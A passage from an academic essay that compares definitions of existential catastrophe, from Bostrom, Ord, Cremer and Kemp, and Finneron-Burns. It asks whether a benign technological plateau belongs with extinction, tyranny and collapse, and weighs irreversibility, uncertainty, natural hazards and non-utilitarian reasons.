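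Separate names would have prevented the confusion over Ord's estimate, but they do not distinguish benign outcomes from atrocious ones. "Plateauing" still covers both Bostrom's oppressive world regime and Cremer and Kemp's billion peaceful years. "Flawed realisation" covers both a civilisation that fills the galaxies with torture and one that merely wastes most of what it has. The proposer is probably right that few theories give high priority to preventing the milder outcomes in both groups, but almost every theory would condemn the worst ones. The names follow Bostrom's classes, which depend on technology, so they have the same problem critics found in the original category.

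### Five cases compared

The table shows whether each definition counts each of five cases as an existential catastrophe. In the first, a war kills everyone this century. In the second, a tyranny makes nearly everybody miserable for as long as humanity lasts. In the third, a collapse leaves people at subsistence level for good. The fourth is the benign plateau. In the fifth, humans gradually and peacefully give way to descendants who live at least as well as we do and eventually reach technological maturity.

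| Definition | Extinction | Tyranny | Collapse | Benign plateau | Worthy successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's four classes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| End of *Homo sapiens* within a million years | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, if by then |
| End of intelligent, sentient life from Earth within a million years | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Extinction or civilisational collapse | Yes | No | Yes | No | Depends on "human" |
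| Extinction or a dystopia that most theories reject | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Permanent loss of nearly all lives worth living | Yes | Yes | Depends on the lives | No | No |

Definitions that refer only to extinction are the easiest to apply. They exclude the benign plateau without requiring an argument about what people there are missing, but they also exclude the tyranny. Adding collapse to the definition covers survivors living at subsistence level but still excludes the tyranny. Only the last two definitions in the table count the tyranny and exclude the plateau, and both rely on a judgement about how well people live.

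They are least certain about collapse. A world without medicine, where nearly half of all children die, would be harsh enough to count as a dystopia under many theories. An anarcho-primitivist would disagree, and a hunter-gatherer who survives childhood may have a life well worth living. Someone who thinks such lives are good on the whole could still object to the collapse because it replaced better lives, but the same objection would apply to the plateau.

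The schemes that split the concept assign each case to a heading without saying whether it is an existential catastrophe.

| Case | Cremer and Kemp's inquiries | Two names | Four names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Extinction risks and extinction ethics | Extinction | Extinction |
| Tyranny | Existential ethics | Stagnation | Plateauing or flawed realisation |
| Collapse | Catastrophic risks and existential ethics | Stagnation | Collapse |
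| Benign plateau | Existential ethics | Stagnation | Plateauing |
| Worthy successors | Extinction risks and extinction ethics | Neither | None |

Cremer and Kemp's scheme classes the case of the peaceful successors as extinction because the scheme is about *Homo sapiens*. This does less harm than it would in a definition of catastrophe, since people working on extinction ethics can still conclude that some extinctions are good. Both sets of names avoid the problem by keeping Bostrom's reference to Earth-originating intelligent life. The set of four handles collapse better than the set of two, but it still gives a tyranny that halts technology the same name as the plateau. It would be clearer to distinguish futures without people, futures in which people live badly, and futures in which they live well but could have lived better.

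A government or donor cannot work out from any of these schemes how much to spend on each kind of risk. Someone with a fixed budget still has to decide whether a 1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny matters more than a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

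## What a defence of the concept has to show

A defence of Bostrom's broad category has to identify something that extinction, tyranny, collapse and stagnation have in common and that affects what we should do about them. A donor with a fixed budget, for example, would find the category useful if everything in it called for the same kind of response. The defence also has to explain why technological maturity matters to people who have no particular utopia in mind. Few people are total utilitarians, so it has to give everyone else a reason to use the concept.

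Anyone who believes that 10^52 lives are at stake already has an answer to these criticisms. The later sections of Bostrom's 2013 article contain several arguments for readers who do not believe this.

### Losing the chance to do better

The best candidate for a common feature is irreversibility. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so, as Bostrom says, we have to get our precautions right the first time. He admits that few institutions can do this reliably. If all his classes of catastrophe are irreversible, grouping them has the practical purpose of identifying where we cannot rely on trial and error.

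Extinction is about as irreversible as anything can be. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth in the billion years or so before the Sun makes it uninhabitable, but Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, and less likely if the disaster also killed the great apes. Even if one did evolve, it might lack the qualities we value. A stable tyranny is similarly irreversible because the regime can stop the many subjects who would like to live differently.

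Whether a benign plateau is irreversible depends on why technology has stopped advancing. If people have used up the metals and fuels they needed, they cannot advance any further. If they are free to resume research and always choose not to, they will never reach technological maturity, but the plateau is not irreversible, because they could still end it.

Greaves mentions that the definition could require irreversibility as well as permanence, though this would complicate it. A plateau that every generation freely chose would then not be an existential catastrophe, even if it lasted for a billion years. It would also not call for special foresight, because people who found life on the plateau worse than they had hoped could start inventing things again.

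A defender can reply that people might lose the choice to resume research. After ten thousand years without it, they might have forgotten how to do it, or might teach their children that curiosity is wicked. This could happen, but if the choice stays open, people are unlikely to make it the same way for a billion years. If there is one chance in a thousand each century that they decide to resume research, the probability that they have still not done so after a million years is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. So if a plateau lasts for a billion years, either every generation has good reasons to stay there, or something has taken the choice away. In the first case, only someone who already values the mature future much more highly would call the plateau a catastrophe. In the second, we should try to prevent whatever took the choice away, such as indoctrination or the loss of scientific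 knowledge.

Irreversibility is also not enough by itself. Doctors eradicated smallpox, and everyone hopes that this is permanent. Extinction is different because it ends every chance of doing better. In a passage MichaelA quotes, Ord explains that his definition refers to humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. If we fail, Ord writes, the "capacity to push towards what is best" will vanish from the world. People on a plateau still have that capacity, and they could become kinder and fairer, settle old quarrels and write better music.

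This suggests that the common feature, more precisely, is that nobody is left who can recognise and correct humanity's mistakes. Extinction has this feature, and so does a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Permanent collapse has it in part, because people struggling to find food can recognise an injustice but may be able to do little about it. A freely chosen plateau does not have it. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to group most of the cases Bostrom groups, but not to include the plateau, which is the case critics object to.

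### Finding out what is worth wanting

Defenders could still say that a plateau is bad because technological maturity is worth having on almost any view of what is good. Bostrom's argument for this starts from ignorance. We may be confused about what is valuable, and we may not yet be able even to imagine the best ends that humanity could pursue. We should therefore preserve our ability to recognise value and to steer the future towards it, and ideally improve that ability. He thinks the best way to do this is to make sure that there will be a future version of humanity with great powers and a tendency to use them wisely. He describes the state we should aim for with four conditions:

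- People have far more intelligence and knowledge than we do, and sounder judgement.
- They are much better at solving problems that need worldwide cooperation.
- They have much more advanced technology and more physical resources.
- Their values have not become corrupted on the way, and if possible have improved.

None of this mentions bliss, galaxies or digital minds. Bostrom even says in a note that humanity should ideally acquire the means of collective euthanasia, for the unlikely event that it decides after long deliberation that a quick end would be best. Because he leaves that option open, it is hard to accuse him of imposing a utopia.

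But advanced technology is only one of the four conditions, and another of Bostrom's examples suggests it may not be the one we most need. He imagines a completely reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, we might choose a future that looked best at the time but turned out to be dismally flawed. The genie can provide anything mature technology could, but poor judgement would still put us in danger.

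The argument also gives us a reason to keep maturity possible, which is different from a reason to reach it. Suppose life on a plateau is worth 60, and a mature future is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20 because we do not yet know how good posthuman lives would be. If we had to choose permanently now, each option would have an expected value of 60. If we can live on the plateau until we find out, we will move on only if the mature future is worth 100. The expected value is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80, so keeping the choice open is worth 20.

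In half of these cases, people investigate, learn that the plateau is better and stay there. They have preserved their options and chosen well, but they meet Bostrom's criterion for permanent stagnation because they never reach technological maturity. His headline definition more sensibly excludes these cases, since the people in them have lost no potential for desirable development. The argument from ignorance therefore defends the headline definition well, but does little to justify treating permanent stagnation as a class of existential risk.

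Bostrom could answer that people on a plateau might never find out what is valuable, because doing so may take far more intelligence than we have, and we may need advanced technology to get it. If so, we would learn nothing by waiting, and staying on the plateau is worth only 60. Developing the technology, learning the truth and then choosing would be worth 80 if it was safe and people could still return to the plateau. With a 25 per cent chance that the attempt ended in a catastrophe worth 0, it would be worth 0.75 × 80 = 60, no better than staying. So we may have reason to take some risk to become wiser, but how much depends on how much we would learn, which nobody knows.

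The argument from ignorance is for people who are unsure what a mature future would be worth, and it adds little to Bostrom's population figures if it has to rely on them. It would be relying on them if the objection to this example were that its numbers are too close together, given that a mature future could contain 10^52 lives.

Bostrom gives another argument from uncertainty. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity without affecting humans or any other beings that matter morally. We may not know whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but if its loss might be bad and certainly is not good, we have a reason to prevent it. He concludes that we can count a situation as an existential risk if we reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even if there is in fact nothing wrong with it.

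This would let a defender include the plateau without proving that it is bad. But the biodiversity example works only because the loss has no possible benefit, whereas stopping technology might spare us a catastrophe. Reaching maturity might also be bad, for instance if it is wrong to replace human beings with something else. By the same reasoning, both the plateau and the future that it prevents could count as existential risks.

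### Options that maturity could close

A civilisation that can do nearly everything might seem to have every option a less advanced one has, and more, since it could leave its capabilities unused and live exactly like the people on the plateau. If that were right, reaching maturity would be the best way to keep options open.

Some of Bostrom's own examples suggest otherwise. In what he calls ephemeral realisation, a type of flawed realisation, humanity at first uses mature technology well, but in a way that cannot last. People might split into rival factions that nobody could reunite, because the approach to maturity was the last good chance to create a single worldwide authority. The factions might then use up the resources of space in a race to claim them. To explain how a collapse could be permanent, Bostrom also mentions a discovery that would let tiny groups bring down civilisation and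 that nobody could erase. People who had made such a discovery could not simply give up the knowledge and return to a quieter life.

People's wishes might change as well. The fourth condition requires that our values not become corrupted, but somebody has to decide what counts as corruption. Suppose people become posthuman and stop caring about raising children. They may regard this as an improvement, while their ancestors would have thought it a disaster. They could still go back to their old life but would never want to, just as contented people on the plateau could advance but never want to, so either both groups have lost an option or neither has.

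Bostrom also argues that mature technology would allow a far more efficient use of matter, energy and time for creating value. This is convincing for things people want more of, such as health, leisure or happy lives, but less so for things they want to respect or preserve. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can value and want to last without wanting more Sphinxes. It may be so valuable partly because there is only one. Someone who values wild places in this way can use technology to protect them, but would gain little from near-total control over nature, and might lose what they value.

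A modest change would make the benchmark fit the argument from ignorance better. Bostrom already counts a civilisation as mature if it could "easily and quickly" develop the technologies it lacks. The benchmark could instead require only a secure ability to develop them over thousands of years. By his own account, even a delay of several million years is brief compared with the future at stake. People who freely chose to stop developing new technology, but kept their libraries and universities open, would then have preserved what the argument gives them reason to preserve.

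### Asteroids, volcanoes and the Sun

Ord makes a more down-to-earth argument. He warns that natural hazards will eventually destroy a civilisation that gives up further technology, which people can want to avoid without having a vision of utopia.

Natural hazards are not urgent, though. Bostrom infers that they are unlikely to destroy humanity in the next hundred years, because we have survived them for hundreds of thousands. If they wiped out a species like ours once every 10,000 years on average, our chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been e^−20, or about one in 500 million. An average of once every 200,000 years fits our history much better, and gives a risk of about 0.05 per cent a century. Our survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to observe it. But Bostrom adds that direct study of asteroids, eruptions and similar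 hazards also indicates an extremely small risk over a century.

Over longer periods, a small annual risk matters a great deal. If the risk were one in 200,000 a year, a plateau of a billion people would last 200,000 years on average and contain about 2 × 10^12 lives. If it lasted a billion years, it would contain 10^16, or 5,000 times as many. People on the plateau therefore have a strong reason to protect themselves.

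People would not need mature technology to survive natural dangers. Bostrom himself says that any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids, and he describes a plateau as progress that levels off "perhaps somewhat higher than the present level". Stored food and shelters might carry enough people through a volcanic winter. Escaping the Sun is much harder, because people would have to leave the Earth, but they have a billion years to learn how. They would need spacecraft and somewhere to live, but not the highest feasible productivity. Cremer and Kemp's civilisation lasts for a billion years, so it must have dealt with the asteroids and volcanoes. Natural dangers may make such a future less likely, but they cannot explain what would be wrong with it.

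Acquiring new technology is dangerous too. Bostrom thinks that most existential risk in the foreseeable future comes from human activity, and reports that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent total existential risk this century are fairly typical, though subjective. If natural hazards had a one in 200,000 chance each year of causing an existential catastrophe, the cumulative risk would take about 21,000 years to reach 10 per cent. A civilisation worried only about natural hazards could spend most of that time making its technology safe.

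But stopping technological development today would not make us safe, because we already have nuclear weapons and can engineer viruses. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can last a long time on its launch pad and even longer drifting through space, but in mid-air it will soon run out of fuel. If it burned just enough to hover, it would stay in place for longer and then crash, so it should burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. He concludes that humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory rather than a state in which it could remain for some time. A sustainable trajectory is a path of development with a high probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and eventually reaching maturity.

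The comparison of civilisation to a rocket in flight is a good warning against freezing the world as it is. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used a 0.1 per cent annual chance of human extinction in one of its calculations. At that rate, a civilisation that stayed as it was would last about a thousand years on average. But some rockets can land. If people dismantled their nuclear weapons, put dangerous viruses out of reach and learned to deflect asteroids, they would remove major dangers of their own making and be much better protected from natural ones than earlier societies were. A benign plateau is a safe state of this kind, so the comparison gives us a reason only against stopping while today's dangers remain.

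Bostrom has reasons to think that a mature civilisation would be even safer. Colonies on many planets would survive a disaster on any one of them, few dangerous technologies would remain undiscovered, and superintelligent advisers could foresee most threats. Suppose that a well-protected plateau carried a risk of one in a million a year, while reaching maturity carried a single risk of 10 per cent and no danger afterwards. The total risk on the plateau would stay below 10 per cent for about 105,000 years, so maturity would be safer only over longer periods. The argument from survival therefore favours maturity mainly for people who already give great weight to the very distant future. Even they could wait for the 10 per cent risk to fall, since Bostrom also says that we do not know the safest route.

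### Reasons that do not depend on adding up lives

People who are not total utilitarians may care about humanity's future because of what they owe to the past, because humanity has unfinished projects, or because they want humanity to behave well. Bostrom and Ord both offer such reasons. Cremer and Kemp reply that these explain why people with different moral views should worry about extinction, but not why they should accept strong longtermism.

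The reply is correct but limited, since one can use the concept of existential risk without being a strong longtermist. Somebody might think that losing humanity's future would be terrible in a distinctive way and still believe that hospitals should come first. Bostrom accepts that moral theories may differ substantially on how much priority existential risk should get. A defence of the concept depends more on which outcomes each reason covers.

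| Reason | Extinction | Tyranny | Collapse | Benign plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killing is wrong | If people cause it | Only the killings | Only the killings | No |
| We should pass on what we inherited | Yes | In part | Yes | No |
| Humanity's projects are unfinished | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Some of science |
| People strongly want a better future | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if they want more technology |
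| A civilisation should be prudent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Could favour it |

The least controversial reason concerns killing. Bostrom argues that if a small genocide is wrong, and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everybody is presumably wrong too. Similarly, he argues that the more people a natural disaster would kill, the more reason we have to prevent it. Neither argument applies to a plateau, where people live out their natural lives.

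Bostrom also suggests that we may be custodians of an inheritance from our ancestors, with a duty to hand it on. A civilisation on a technological plateau could hand on everything it received. He adds that we should not abandon the epic of human civilisation when it is so far from a natural end. A civilisation that stayed on a plateau for a billion years would hardly have abandoned it. Cremer and Kemp also cite the view that humanity has no natural lifespan or shape. If that is right, there is no proper ending for us to miss.

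Robert Adams's view of humanity as a network of shared projects seems to support Bostrom more, because it includes a potentially endless search for scientific knowledge. A civilisation that stopped building better instruments would eventually have to give up part of that search. But in the passage Bostrom quotes, Adams also values a more just and peaceful society, the arts, and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren, all of which could continue on the plateau. He thinks the connection between humanity's future and its past matters in addition to how well people live. A plateau would preserve that connection, which a rapid change into digital posthumans might break.

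Those who care most about the highest achievements have the best non-utilitarian reason to regret a plateau. In Parfit's account, which Finneron-Burns quotes, they see little value in the mere sum of happiness and think extinction would be so bad because it would prevent further progress in science, the arts and justice, whose highest achievements lie centuries ahead. If the greatest discoveries need technology that people on the plateau refuse to build, those who hold this view would count stagnation as a serious loss. It would still be a much smaller loss than extinction, which would also end progress in the arts and justice.

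Cremer and Kemp report that one non-utilitarian reason for concern about existential risk is that it cultivates "civilisational virtues". A prudent civilisation, for example, would not risk its whole future on a machine or a virus that it did not understand. Prudence is a reason to prevent any irreversible disaster, but a cautious person might well think it prudent to stay on the technological plateau. A defender could appeal to curiosity and courage instead, but would then have to explain why a civilisation needs more of them than of caution.

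### When people survive but humanity does not

Finneron-Burns gives a non-utilitarian argument for grouping some futures in which people survive with extinction. In her first case, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can meet their needs but can never rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the third, every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. *Homo sapiens* survives in all three, but she thinks humanity has ended, because by "humanity" she means human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

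Her account helps defenders by explaining why the word "existential" could apply to a disaster with survivors. It also fits an example she discusses from Johann Frick, in which each generation starts again without knowing that any earlier one existed. Frick says that much of what we mean by "humanity" would then be gone. Bostrom's endless cycle of collapse and recovery could be much like this. But it is uncomfortable to say that humanity no longer exists in a world full of tortured people, who would need help as much as anyone ever has.

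On Finneron-Burns's account, the benign plateau does not count as an existential catastrophe, because the people there reason, have a culture and flourish. Some technologically mature futures do count. If conscious machines or uploaded minds replaced us, she would say that humanity had ended, even if they lived splendidly and made all our discoveries for us. She defends this with Bernard Williams's idea that something, perhaps including our kinship with other human beings, can matter from our point of view without having cosmic importance. A critic could call this a prejudice in favour of our own species. Still, someone who accepts her account can group tyranny and collapse with extinction, leave out the plateau, and include a future that Bostrom might consider a great success.

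Her earlier view, that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, rests on contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong only if someone could reasonably object to a principle that permitted it. People who never exist cannot object, and no individual has a complaint about the loss of civilisation in itself. The remaining complaints, about pain, early death and trauma, also apply to tyranny and a violent collapse, but not to a peaceful plateau.

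Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in a theory like hers rules out giving possible people a claim to exist. If they are right, people who would have lived only in a technologically mature future might have a complaint against stagnation. But people who exist only because technology stagnated would have a complaint against progress. Contractualists usually compare individual complaints without adding them up, so the mature future's larger population would not settle this conflict. Extinction is a simpler case because it prevents all possible future people from existing, rather than replacing some with others.

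Finneron-Burns also notes that what is good for humanity can be bad for its members. If climate change threatens us with extinction, we might have to sacrifice so much to prevent it that people alive today would suffer. She is not sure that the value of humanity could outweigh their suffering. Someone who shares her doubt could use the concept of existential risk and still refuse some of the sacrifices that would reduce the risk.
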